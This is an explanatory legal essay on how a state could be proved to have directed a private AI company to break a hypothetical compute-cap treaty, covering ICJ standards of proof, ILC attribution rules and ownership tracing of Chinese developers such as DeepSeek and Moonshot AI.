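# Proving that a state directed a private AI company: evidence and standards of proof

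## What has to be proved and who has to prove it

The international law of state responsibility determines when a country must answer for breaking its obligations. A country generally answers for what its officials do, not for what private companies do on its territory. The exceptions would matter a great deal under a treaty limiting artificial intelligence, because private companies train most of the world's most capable models.

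Suppose a treaty caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model, and a developer (a company that trains advanced AI models) exceeds the cap. Its shareholders are officially private, and its government denies any part in the decision. Other parties to the treaty believe a ministry ordered the training run and want to hold the government responsible. No such treaty was in force in December 2026, and no court has yet decided such a case about an AI company, so the relevant law comes from disputes in other fields, mostly over armed groups and hackers.

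### Two separate facts

The accusing states have to prove both that the developer trained a model above the cap and that the government was behind it. Both requirements come from the definition of a wrongful act in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles. The Commission is the United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law, and most courts and governments treat its Articles as the general rules on state responsibility. Under the Articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution means legally treating a person's or a company's conduct as the conduct of a state.

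Proof that the developer broke the cap does not prove that the state is responsible for its conduct. The treaty binds the states that joined it, not the developer. Inspectors who obtain the electricity records, a count of the chips in the data centre and the logs of the training run can work out how much computing the developer used. But those records would look the same if a minister had ordered the run, if the chief executive had taken the risk to gain a commercial lead, or if the developer had hidden the whole project from its own regulator. Inspectors could therefore be nearly certain about the computing and have no evidence of the government's role. Similarly, a leaked order to exceed the cap does not show that anyone carried it out. A government may also be at fault for failing to supervise the company, if the treaty requires supervision, but that is a different breach and the accuser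 would not need to prove an order.

Lawyers who work on hacking have dealt with this gap for longer than anyone in AI governance. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three activities that are all called attribution. Two Chinese and two European legal scholars wrote the report together.

- Technical attribution is forensic work on where an operation came from, how it worked and what equipment it used. For a training run, it would mean showing which data centre did the computing and which company was running it.
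- Political attribution is a government's public declaration that another state is to blame, often on the strength of intelligence or a reading of the other state's interests.
- Legal attribution is the conclusion, under the rules of state responsibility, that the conduct counts as the state's own.

A foreign minister who announces that another state's ministry was plainly behind the run has made a political attribution. The announcement may sour negotiations or win support from allies, but it does not by itself entitle the minister's government to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use in response to another state's wrongful act. Chen and colleagues write that countermeasures first require a wrongful act that is legally attributable to the other state.

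The technical step is probably easier for AI training than for hacking. A hacker can route an attack through computers in several countries, while a very large training run needs a building full of chips and a large power supply. These physical requirements do not make it easier to prove that a state directed the company.

### The links between a company and a state

Three of the ILC Articles could connect a developer to its government. Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence services, whose official conduct is always the state's own. A company with no official status can also count as an organ, but only if it depends completely on the state and has no operational autonomy. Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and it applies only while they are using that authority. Chen and colleagues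 give the example of internet providers that are legally required to carry out surveillance. A developer with a statutory job of vetting other companies' models would fall under Article 5 while vetting them, but probably not while training its own model for sale.

It would help an accuser to show that the developer falls under either article. A state is responsible for the official acts of its organs and of bodies with governmental authority, even when they exceed their powers or disobey orders, so the accuser would not have to find an order for the particular run. But a developer with its own management, outside investors and paying customers will rarely meet the conditions of either article.

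That leaves Article 8, under which a private company's conduct is the state's if the company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. "State direction" is short for all three. Chen and colleagues treat each as a separate link, though lawyers often read them as a single test. Instructions are the simplest link, because the state orders or requests the conduct. The order need not be detailed, but it has to cover the operation in question. If a ministry told the developer to train a model within the cap and the developer exceeded it on its own initiative, the excess is the developer's own conduct. Direction means a continuing relationship in which the state leads and guides the company without issuing express orders. Courts and scholars have said least about direction, so it is hard to predict what evidence would satisfy a judge.

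Most courts and scholars judge control by the effective control test of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. The ICJ set out the test in 1986, when Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom the US government had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that this support did not make the rebels' abuses American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. According to Chen and colleagues, the test requires the state to control the specific operation from start to finish and keep the power to make it fail. Their example is a state that secretly hires a software company to plant malicious code in a widely used program, oversees the work and makes sure that the program reaches the intended targets.

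The accuser therefore needs evidence linking the state to the particular training run. Under Article 8 it is not enough for a state to fund a private group, supply it with tools, encourage it, tolerate it or give it general support. A state shareholding, cheap electricity and a minister's speech about winning the AI race all show general influence over the developer, but a government could have that influence without knowing about the run. A directive naming the run would be much stronger evidence, as would proof that an official had to approve each stage and could have stopped it.

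The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in 1999. It held that an organised armed group's acts can be attributed to a state that has "overall control" of the group, meaning that the state supports the group and helps to plan its activities. Some scholars would extend this test to hacking, where states work through deniable proxies. Chen and colleagues accept that such a rule may develop for cyber operations but think it is too early to treat it as law. An accuser who relied on overall control in a case about an AI company would first have to persuade the judges to apply a test for armed groups to a business. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for a private act afterwards if it acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own, but this does not cover a government that denies any involvement.

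### The burden of proof

The ILC Articles contain no rules on how to prove any of this. The Commission deliberately left them out, stating in its commentary, which Chen and colleagues quote, that questions of evidence and proof "fall entirely outside the scope of the articles". The rules on proof come mainly from court practice.

The burden of proof determines which side must prove a disputed fact, while the standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. The ICJ addressed them under separate headings in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), its judgment of 19 November on the treatment of the Rohingya. The standard is very high for charges as grave as genocide, and Marko Milanovic notes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that the Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence.

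The party that alleges a fact must generally prove it. The ICJ stated this rule in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), a case that Guinea brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo over the arrest and expulsion of a Guinean businessman. According to an account of the Myanmar case in Just Security, the applicant carries the burden on every element of its claim, and the respondent carries none. The Court must reject the claim if the applicant's evidence is weak. Even if the respondent produces nothing, the Court still has to examine the applicant's evidence and may find it insufficient. A government that did not answer the accusation about the training run would therefore not lose for that reason alone.

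The judges in *Diallo* added that the rule is not absolute and that the burden varies with the kind of fact at issue. Guinea complained that officials had denied Diallo certain procedural guarantees. The Court did not insist that Guinea prove that negative, since a public authority that has followed the proper procedure can normally produce documents to show it. This reasoning is of limited help to someone who claims that a ministry ordered a training run, because the accuser alleges that something happened and the government would have to prove that it did not. The reasoning would fit better if the treaty obliged governments to license large training runs and the complaint was that a government had let one go ahead without a licence, since the government would then hold the records needed to settle the matter.

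Some writers on cyber conflict, among them Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, want to reverse the burden of proof, so that the state whose infrastructure was the source of a wrongful operation would have to prove that it was not responsible. They argue that this state can question the people involved and examine the machines, while the victim usually cannot. The argument extends easily to AI, because the accused government has access to the ministry's correspondence, the regulator's files and the data centre itself.

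Chen and colleagues find no such reversal of the burden of proof in current law. The Chinese scholars rely on a 2015 report in which a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed that signs that an operation started on a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The Chinese scholars infer that the accusing state must provide the evidence, and that it must amount to more than a first indication. The European scholars add that the territorial state has a duty to stop a wrongful operation under way on its infrastructure, but that this duty does not shift the burden of proof. In disputes that never reach a court, the Chinese scholars would still apply the ordinary burden, while the Europeans accept only a general expectation that an accuser will substantiate its claim.

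Four academics writing in a personal capacity cannot settle the law, and their subject was hacking. Still, scholars from two sides that often disagree about cyber accusations reached the same answer on reversing the burden of proof, and it is hard to see why a court would go further for AI. A government would also find it difficult to meet a reversed burden honestly. To show that no official gave an order, it would have to open the files of every ministry and intelligence service that might have given one, and its accusers could always say that a file was missing. Every country that hosts large developers would face this difficulty, the United States as much as China. States could still agree to reverse the burden in an AI treaty, even if existing law does not provide for it.

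### Who would decide

The ICJ could hear the case only if the states on both sides had consented. A state can consent to the Court's jurisdiction for a single dispute, through a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration. If the parties disagree about whether they have consented, the Court decides under Article 36 of its Statute (discussed in Tomuschat 2019). The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua litigation, and China has none in force. The realistic way to bring either before the Court is through a clause in the AI treaty itself, and a government that foresaw trouble could refuse to accept such a clause. The developer could not be a party, because only states can.

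The more likely forum is a treaty body, such as an inspectorate or council created to check compliance. It would have whatever powers its members gave it, so the negotiators would have to decide whether it could rule on attribution or only on whether a training run exceeded the cap.

Without either, each state would judge for itself. It could impose sanctions or indict individuals under its own law. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, points out that allies can take such measures in parallel, but that their separate measures don't amount to a joint finding that someone broke international law. Countermeasures carry more risk, because a state that blames the wrong government may itself commit a wrongful act by retaliating. Chen and colleagues disagree about how much evidence a state needs before acting alone. The Europeans among them find no specific standard in international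 law, while the Chinese scholars argue for a minimum threshold but concede that nobody has clearly defined it.

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, so a developer has no international cap to break. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported the two countries' first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Days later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which also reported a promise of faster work on military crisis communications. The two official announcements, which appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for a line of communication and an exchange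 of views on risks and benefits. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A government could use the incident channel to raise a suspicion about a training run, but neither official announcement mentions a power to inspect a data centre or to rule on who ordered the run.

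## How strong the proof must be before the International Court of Justice

If an AI treaty let its parties take disputes to the ICJ, an accusing state would want to know how much evidence the judges expected. Farnelli (2022), in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*, notes that the Court's Statute, Rules and Practice Directions for litigants do not mention a standard of proof. The judges choose the standard themselves, often without naming it, so lawyers have to infer it from the wording and results of earlier cases.

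### The ladder of standards

Scholars arrange the possible standards as a ladder, from the easiest to meet to the hardest.

- Prima facie evidence establishes a fact if the other side does not rebut it. A claims commission of the United States and Mexico applied this idea in 1926. If an accuser produced a ministry's letter approving the training run, the government would have to answer the letter or lose the point.
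- The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of evidence, requires a fact to be more likely true than not. If the probabilities are equal, the party with the burden of proof loses.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes a fact highly probable. The standard comes from American courts, which use it in some civil cases.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt brings the judge close to certainty. Criminal courts in common law countries such as England and the United States require it.

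Prima facie evidence differs from the other standards because its main effect is to oblige the opponent to produce something in reply, but the burden of proof stays with the accuser. None of the standards has an official percentage. Lawyers who speak of probability here mean how strongly a judge believes something, or how well the evidence justifies the belief, and they do not expect a calculation.

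Many countries do not use this ladder of standards. In France, Italy and Germany, judges ask whether the evidence has convinced them, in both civil and criminal cases. They call this intimate conviction, though it is less subjective than it sounds, since they have to reason from logic and experience and show that reasoning in their decisions. Farnelli concludes that national legal systems differ too much to supply a general principle that would bind the ICJ, and that choosing the standard is inherent in the Court's power to weigh evidence. The ICJ's judges come from both traditions, which probably helps to explain why they rarely name one of these standards. They use phrases such as "sufficient", "convincing" and "fully conclusive" instead. Several scholars read these as other names for the familiar standards, but the Court has never said which phrase corresponds to which standard.

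### What the Court required between 1949 and 2024

The rule that graver charges need stronger proof goes back to *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the first dispute between states that the Court decided. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain sued Albania over the deaths and damage. It alleged, among other things, that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines in collusion with Albania. Karel Kovacic, a former lieutenant-commander in the Yugoslav navy, testified that he had seen crews loading mines onto the ships at the port of Sibenik a few days before the explosions. Britain also relied on the close military alliance between Yugoslavia and Albania. The Court asked naval experts to visit Sibenik and the Albanian coast.

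The judges held that Britain had not proved collusion. They wrote that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state required a degree of certainty that the evidence did not reach. Albania still lost, because the judges inferred from the circumstances that it must have known about the minefield, and it had not warned the ships.

The collusion claim resembles an accusation of state direction because Britain was trying to prove a secret arrangement between a government and whoever carried out the act. Testimony from a witness to the preparations, together with a known alliance, was not enough. An engineer's testimony that ministry officials visited a data centre shortly before a training run would probably also be insufficient.

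In *Nicaragua* (1986), the Court required convincing evidence of the facts even though the United States had stopped taking part after losing its challenge to the Court's jurisdiction. The judges had plenty of evidence that the United States supported the contras, including a statement by a former contra leader and a guerrilla warfare manual that the CIA had supplied. But they found "no clear evidence" that the United States exercised enough control to make the contras its agents in everything they did.

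In the same judgment, the Court held the United States responsible for mines that damaged ships in Nicaraguan ports early in 1984, even though the people who laid them were not formally American personnel. It found that the US president had authorised a government agency to lay the mines, and that people paid by the agency or acting on its instructions had laid them under the supervision of American agents. Nicaragua could connect the mining to a specific authorisation, but it could show only American support for most of the contras' conduct.

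In *Oil Platforms* (2003), Iran sued the United States for destroying Iranian oil installations in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The United States claimed self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had attacked first. In one incident, a mine had damaged an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*. The main evidence against Iran was that the US Navy had found other moored mines in the same area, with serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines, including some found aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

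A judge applying the balance of probabilities might well have blamed Iran for that mine. The standard of proof alone did not decide the case, because the Court had other reasons for rejecting the self-defence argument, including doubts about whether the American response was necessary and proportionate. Still, the passage on serial numbers should caution anyone hoping to prove state direction from physical evidence. If investigators traced the chips in a data centre to a consignment bought by a ministry, they would have a strong lead on where the hardware came from but much weaker evidence of who ordered the training run.

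*Armed Activities* (2005) concerned Uganda's military intervention in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Court found that Ugandan soldiers had killed and tortured civilians and looted natural resources, and it described the evidence as credible, persuasive or convincing in different parts of the judgment. It did not announce a special standard for the killings, despite their gravity. It held Uganda responsible for looting by its officers and soldiers but could not conclude that the government had a policy of exploiting Congolese resources.

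The Congo had also accused Uganda of creating and controlling a rebel group, the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo. Uganda admitted training and arming the group. The judges found that none of Articles 4, 5 and 8 of the ILC Articles applied, because they had seen no "probative evidence" that Uganda controlled how the group used this support.

The International Court of Justice (2007) stated the standard in most detail in its *Bosnia v. Serbia* judgment (paragraphs 208 to 210). Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. It argued that the balance of probabilities should apply, because it was alleging a breach of a treaty and the case was not a criminal trial. Serbia replied that such a serious accusation should be proved beyond reasonable doubt. The Court largely sided with Serbia, though it avoided the language of criminal law. It held that charges of exceptional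 gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and that the judges must be fully convinced that the accuser has clearly established the facts.

In paragraph 209, the Court added that the same standard applies to proof of attribution for such acts, which matters more for an AI case than the rest of the passage. An accuser must therefore prove the state's involvement to the same very high standard as the act itself, and a balance of probabilities is not enough.

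Serbia's responsibility for the massacre at Srebrenica depended on this point. The Court accepted that members of the Bosnian Serb army committed genocide there in July 1995, killing more than 7,000 men and boys. Serbia had financed that army and paid many of its officers, but the judges found no proof that Serbia had ordered the massacre or controlled the operation. According to Palassis (2017), the Court cleared Serbia of committing genocide but found that it had violated its obligation to prevent it.

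For the failure to prevent genocide, the Court instead required proof "at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" (paragraph 210). It did not explain how far this falls below fully conclusive evidence, so lawyers can argue about the difference. The different result probably owed more to the facts Bosnia had to prove than to the standard of proof. Bosnia had to show only that the authorities in Belgrade knew of a serious risk of genocide, had influence over the people who might commit it, and did nothing to stop them. It did not have to prove that Belgrade had ordered the genocide.

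In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court applied the *Bosnia* standard to killings by the Yugoslav army and Serb forces in Croatia, and to Serbia's counterclaim about a Croatian offensive in 1995. It found that each side's forces had committed acts listed in the Genocide Convention, but that neither side had proved an intent to destroy a group. Because genocide requires that intent, the Court did not have to decide whether Serbia was responsible for all the forces involved. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) points out that the evidence met the Court's test only for Srebrenica in the Bosnian case and not at all in the Croatian one.

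The proof required can depend on which duty a state is accused of breaking, as *Ukraine v. Russia* (January 2024) shows. Ukraine complained that Russia had not acted against people who were funding armed groups in eastern Ukraine, as a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing requires. Under that treaty a state must investigate allegations it receives, and the Court held that fairly little information triggers this duty. Ukraine did not have to prove that anyone had financed terrorism. It won on this point because it had sent Russia details of suspects and Russia had not investigated them properly. The Court required more evidence before a state had to freeze someone's funds, namely reasonable grounds to suspect that the person would use them for terrorism, and Ukraine lost on that claim.

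Ukraine also accused Russia of racial discrimination in Crimea. The evidence persuaded the judges on one complaint, about schooling in Ukrainian, where the number of pupils had fallen by about 80 per cent in a year. They rejected the claim that disappearances and violence were part of a pattern of ethnic discrimination.

### *The Gambia v. Myanmar*

On 19 November 2026 the Court found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. The vote was nine to six. Marko Milanovic noted the same day, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), that this was an unusually wide split for a case of such importance. The case concerned what Myanmar called clearance operations in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to the online guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the judges found that at least 10,000 people were killed, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh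 and about 392 villages were wholly or partly destroyed. Myanmar denied genocide and said its forces had been fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts.

At the hearings in January, The Gambia's lawyer Philippe Sands invoked the 2007 test when he asked the judges whether they were "fully convinced", according to Courthouse News (2026). The majority used the same words in its answer, and in paragraph 80 of the judgment the Court kept the fully conclusive standard and tied the certainty required to the seriousness of the allegation. Milanovic reports in EJIL: Talk! that the Court did so despite Judge Charlesworth's invitation to take a different approach. He also considers the Court's test indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt.

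The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has only that one paragraph under the heading "Standard of proof", but it has 49 paragraphs on how much weight to give each kind of evidence. This difference suggests that the main dispute was about the evidence. The majority and the minority agreed on the formula but disagreed about what the evidence as a whole showed.

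Six judges dissented jointly. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but they thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the operations, so intent to destroy the Rohingya was not the only reasonable inference. They accused the majority of keeping the old standard in name while treating the evidence more flexibly. Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!, thinks this description is partly true but regards the majority's approach as legitimate overall. The standard still led the Court to reject one of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia alleged, measures to prevent births, because the evidence was not conclusive.

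The judgment is somewhat encouraging for a lawyer preparing an AI case, because it shows that a very high standard can be met without a confession, a written order, or earlier criminal tribunal convictions like those the Court relied on in the Bosnian case. But it helps much less with attribution. AFP's report *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court* (2026) describes killings, rapes and the destruction of villages by Myanmar's own soldiers. An army is a state organ under Article 4, so once the judges knew that soldiers had committed the acts, they did not need to link the state to a private actor.

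Civilians had also joined the attacks. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court held that Myanmar broke its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain them. This is the finding closest to a case about a private company, and it rests on the state's own failure to act.

### Whether the Court should say what it requires

Judges have complained about the Court's vagueness for decades. The best-known complaint is Rosalyn Higgins's separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*. She accepted the general view that graver charges need more reliable evidence, but found little else to guide the parties. She argued that the Court should make clear "what standards of proof it requires to establish what sorts of facts". Judge Thomas Buergenthal objected in the same case that the majority had called the American evidence insufficient without explaining what would have been sufficient.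 Farnelli lists similar doubts from Judge Schwebel in *Nicaragua* and from Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

Because of this uncertainty, a government deciding whether to disclose secret evidence currently has to guess which standard the Court would apply. A government that suspects a rival of directing a developer may hold an intercepted call or have a source inside the company, and disclosing either could destroy it as a source of intelligence. If the Court applied the balance of probabilities, the government might win with company filings and satellite images and withhold the secret material. If the Court required fully conclusive evidence, the government might have to disclose everything or drop the case.

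Farnelli defends the Court's flexible standard of proof as a sensible use of the judges' power and as consistent with general principles of procedure. He finds that when both sides take part, the standard depends on whether the opponent has submitted its own evidence and on how grave the allegation is. When one side stays away, the Court uses a simpler analysis, which he connects to the principle that the parties should have an equal chance to present their cases.

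There are good reasons for this flexibility. The ICJ hears disputes about borders, pollution and massacres, and a single standard would suit some of them badly. A fixed high standard would favour governments that keep few records or hide the ones they have, and a fixed low one would expose states to damaging findings on thin evidence. But flexibility only partly answers Higgins, who wrote that even if the Court did not want to lay down a general rule, it should have been open about the standard it was using in the case before it. Judges can vary the standard and still state it, as they did in *Bosnia*, where they worded it differently for different claims.

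### Whether breaking an AI treaty is a charge of exceptional gravity

No court has decided whether an accusation about AI training is as grave as one of genocide or secret minelaying, or closer to one of a more ordinary treaty breach. If it is a charge of exceptional gravity, the accuser will need fully conclusive evidence of both the training run and the government's role in it.

The accused government would have a respectable argument for the higher standard. The Court first spoke of exceptional gravity in *Corfu Channel*, where the allegation was covert collusion between two governments, so the phrase has never applied only to genocide. Milanovic believes that under existing case law the strict standard would also cover war crimes and crimes against humanity. A government charged with directing a company is accused of promising to observe a limit, secretly having the company break it and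 then lying to its treaty partners. If the treaty exists because its members fear a catastrophe, its preamble will probably describe the danger in grave terms, and the government's lawyers will quote it. They will add that a mistaken finding could lead to sanctions against an innocent country or wreck the agreement.

The accuser would reply that the judges should assess the gravity of the act rather than of the treaty's subject. A training run might exceed a computing cap by five per cent, injure nobody and produce a model that is never released. Terrorism is a grave subject, yet in *Ukraine v. Russia* the Court did not demand conclusive proof of terrorist financing before holding that Russia should have investigated. In *Nicaragua* and *Armed Activities* it dealt with control over armed groups without invoking exceptional gravity, although both cases involved war and many deaths. The accuser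 could also argue that a limit meant to prevent a disaster is of little use if nobody can prove a breach until the disaster has happened.

The more dangerous the treaty's members consider a breach, the harder it is for them to prove one, which puts the government in a somewhat perverse position. Judges may notice this, but the case law gives them no easy way around it. In 2007 the Court rejected Bosnia's argument that a lower standard of proof should apply because it was only alleging a breach of a treaty.

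The Court would most likely apply different standards of proof to different accusations. It would probably require fully conclusive evidence, or something close to it, for a claim that a government secretly ordered a large and deliberate breach. It probably would not require this for a small excess over the cap or a dispute about how to count computing power. The judges would also have good reason to accept a lower standard for a claim that the government failed to license, inspect or investigate the developer, particularly if the treaty specified when those duties arose.

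An accuser should therefore plead failure to supervise alongside state direction if the treaty allows both. Albania lost over mines that nobody proved it had laid, and Serbia lost over a massacre that it had not ordered. A finding of failure to supervise would carry less political weight than a finding that a ministry gave the order, and the government could still say that the company had acted alone.

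## Company ownership records and state funding

To argue that a state directed a private AI developer, an accuser needs evidence connecting the two. Company records are the natural place to start, because many countries publish them and using them exposes no intelligence source. Records of state funding come next. Both can show which officials were in a position to influence the developer, but they seldom show whether anyone ordered the training run.

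### Tracing the owners

An investigator begins by finding the legal entity that did the work. A developer's brand usually covers several companies, and the one with the famous name may own little more than a trademark. The relevant company is the one that employs the engineers, rents the data centre and pays for the electricity. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, warns that the legal names of Chinese operating companies often don't mention the brand.

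The investigator then lists the company's shareholders and the percentage each one holds. If a shareholder is a company, fund or partnership, the investigator lists its owners in the same way, and continues until every chain of ownership ends in a private individual or a public body, such as a ministry or city government.

The look-through stake is the state's share of the developer's capital. The investigator calculates it by multiplying the ownership percentages down each chain and adding the results. The investigator works out voting control separately, without multiplying, because a shareholder with 60 per cent of the votes in one company normally decides how that company votes all of its shares in the next one down.

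Suppose a provincial government's investment fund owns 60 per cent of a management company. The management company runs a limited partnership, a type of fund in which one partner makes the decisions and the others mostly supply money. The management company contributed 2 per cent of the partnership's capital but holds all the votes. The provincial fund contributed 58 per cent directly, and private investors contributed the other 40 per cent. The partnership owns 30 per cent of the developer.

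The province's look-through stake in the developer is:

0.30 × (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.58) = 0.1776, or about 17.8 per cent.

However, the province controls the manager, which casts all of the partnership's votes, so the province decides how the whole 30 per cent block votes. This voting power comes entirely through the manager, which adds less than half a percentage point to the province's financial stake. Nearly all of that stake comes from capital the province contributed directly. An investigator who stopped at 17.8 per cent would greatly understate the province's power over the developer.

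If a private firm owned the manager instead, the province would keep its 17.4 per cent stake but have no votes. The same state money can therefore come with a large block of votes or none, depending on who owns the manager, which has hardly any capital in the developer.

Whether control of a 30 per cent block gives the province control of the developer depends partly on who holds the other shares. The province will lose any vote that needs a simple majority if a founder holds 51 per cent, but it may be able to choose the board if thousands of small investors hold the rest. Managers usually decide on training runs, and shareholders rarely vote on them. The investigator would therefore want to know who appointed the directors and whether any investor has a contractual veto over large projects.

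### DeepSeek's founder and its state investors

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has a structure much like the one in the example, except that its founder runs the partnership. The partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, joined the register of DeepSeek's operating company in November 2026 and holds 17.3 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The partnership's largest investors are the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and the state-owned telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom also contributed.

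Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, owns almost all of the firm that manages the partnership. That firm holds 0.0001 per cent of the partnership's capital. The 31 outside investors supplied the rest and have no votes, according to a Chinese news report by 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each partner's contribution to the partnership, which holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile's investment arm supplied 7.65 per cent of the partnership's capital, giving it an interest of about 1.3 per cent in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites media reports that state capital made up 27 per cent of the round. If so, state-linked investors gained an interest of about 4.7 per cent in DeepSeek through the partnership, but no votes. The state's own indirect stake from the round is probably smaller, because some of these investors, including China Telecom,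 are listed companies with private shareholders.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state investor, put about 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) summarises a report by the news site The Information, whose sources described the fund as the only exception to the round's terms. They said it invested in DeepSeek directly, received voting rights and was exempt from the five-year ban on selling that applied to the other investors. WireScreen put the fund's stake at 0.28 per cent in August.

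An accuser would reasonably ask why a state fund received terms that Tencent did not. But a 0.28 per cent stake cannot outvote anybody, and the reason may be bureaucratic. 杨 reports that one state investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules barred it from joining the partnership structure, and the national fund may have had a similar rule. The share register cannot show whether such a rule explains the different terms, but the negotiating file would help.

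The figures also go out of date quickly. *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies* (Barboza, 2025) put Liang's stake in DeepSeek at 84 per cent in April 2025. WireScreen, the company Barboza runs, calculated 81.6 per cent in August 2026. After the November filing, IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reported a combined direct and indirect stake of about 67.4 per cent.

New shares explain the sharp last fall in Liang's stake. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4 million to 19.9 million yuan, which would reduce an 81.6 per cent stake to 67.4 per cent if its owner neither bought nor sold shares. Liang also votes the new partnership's 17.3 per cent. On these figures he controls roughly 85 per cent of the votes, before counting the outside investors' shares in a similar partnership from the first round. A treaty body examining a training run from July 2026 would need the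 register and voting arrangements as they stood that month.

### Other Chinese developers

WireScreen traced the ownership of five independent Chinese developers on 6 August 2026. WireScreen has a commercial interest in showing that hidden ownership is worth paying to uncover, but it states its method and separates its own calculations from figures in company documents.

| Developer | Founders' stake or control | Government bodies' stake | Basis |
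|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28% | WireScreen's calculation for the Hangzhou company |
| Moonshot AI | 51.8% | 18.1%, across 18 bodies | WireScreen's calculation for the Beijing company |
| StepFun | 99% | State investors joined in January 2026, percentages pending | A register filed before the company's April 2026 conversion |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of shares after a July 2026 share sale; 72.1% of votes at its January listing | No figure given | Listed group |
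| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Listing prospectus |

None of the thirteen direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body, but WireScreen found eighteen government bodies among its indirect investors by tracing funds and partnerships back to their own investors. The largest of these holdings, 7.4 per cent, belongs to the national pension fund. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 per cent, the central government's agency for state-owned companies has 1.3 per cent and the city of Yangzhou has 1 per cent.

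The 18.1 per cent figure depends on which holdings one counts, so two analysts could in good faith report different state stakes from the same registers. WireScreen lists another 4.5 per cent under state enterprises and 3.6 per cent under guidance funds but does not add these to the total, and it leaves out 1.8 per cent held by state-linked insurers.

A combined state holding of 18.1 per cent is weak evidence of state direction. International law treats city governments, like ministries, as part of the state, so the accuser may count all eighteen bodies. But a pension fund and the city of Yangzhou do not act as a single shareholder unless somebody coordinates them. They also hold their interests through funds, whose managers may cast the votes. Even if the bodies acted together, the founder would still hold more than half the capital.

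State ownership is also usually low in older and larger companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, examined fifteen companies that China's science ministry has named AI national champions. In December 2024 the state's average stake was 6.17 per cent, and it had no stake in ten of the companies. Without Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker in which the state owned 41.6 per cent, the average falls to 3.6 per cent. Cheng and Lim conclude that the state is usually a non-controlling investor in private AI companies.

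The text of Cheng and Lim's paper counts three companies with state equity, but its table lists five. They also recorded ownership at the parent company where they could, so the table can miss state stakes in subsidiaries. It lists Tencent at zero, although they report elsewhere that a state fund has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Such stakes can carry special rights, including a veto.

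### Where tracing fails

Chinese filings cover only companies registered in mainland China. WireScreen explains that most of the five developers started with a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, where venture investors and founders held their shares. The holding company's owners do not appear in the Chinese register, and the public generally cannot see the foreign register. The 18.1 per cent is therefore a share of Moonshot's Beijing company and may differ greatly from the state's share of the whole group. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same. This would make their Chinese filings more informative.

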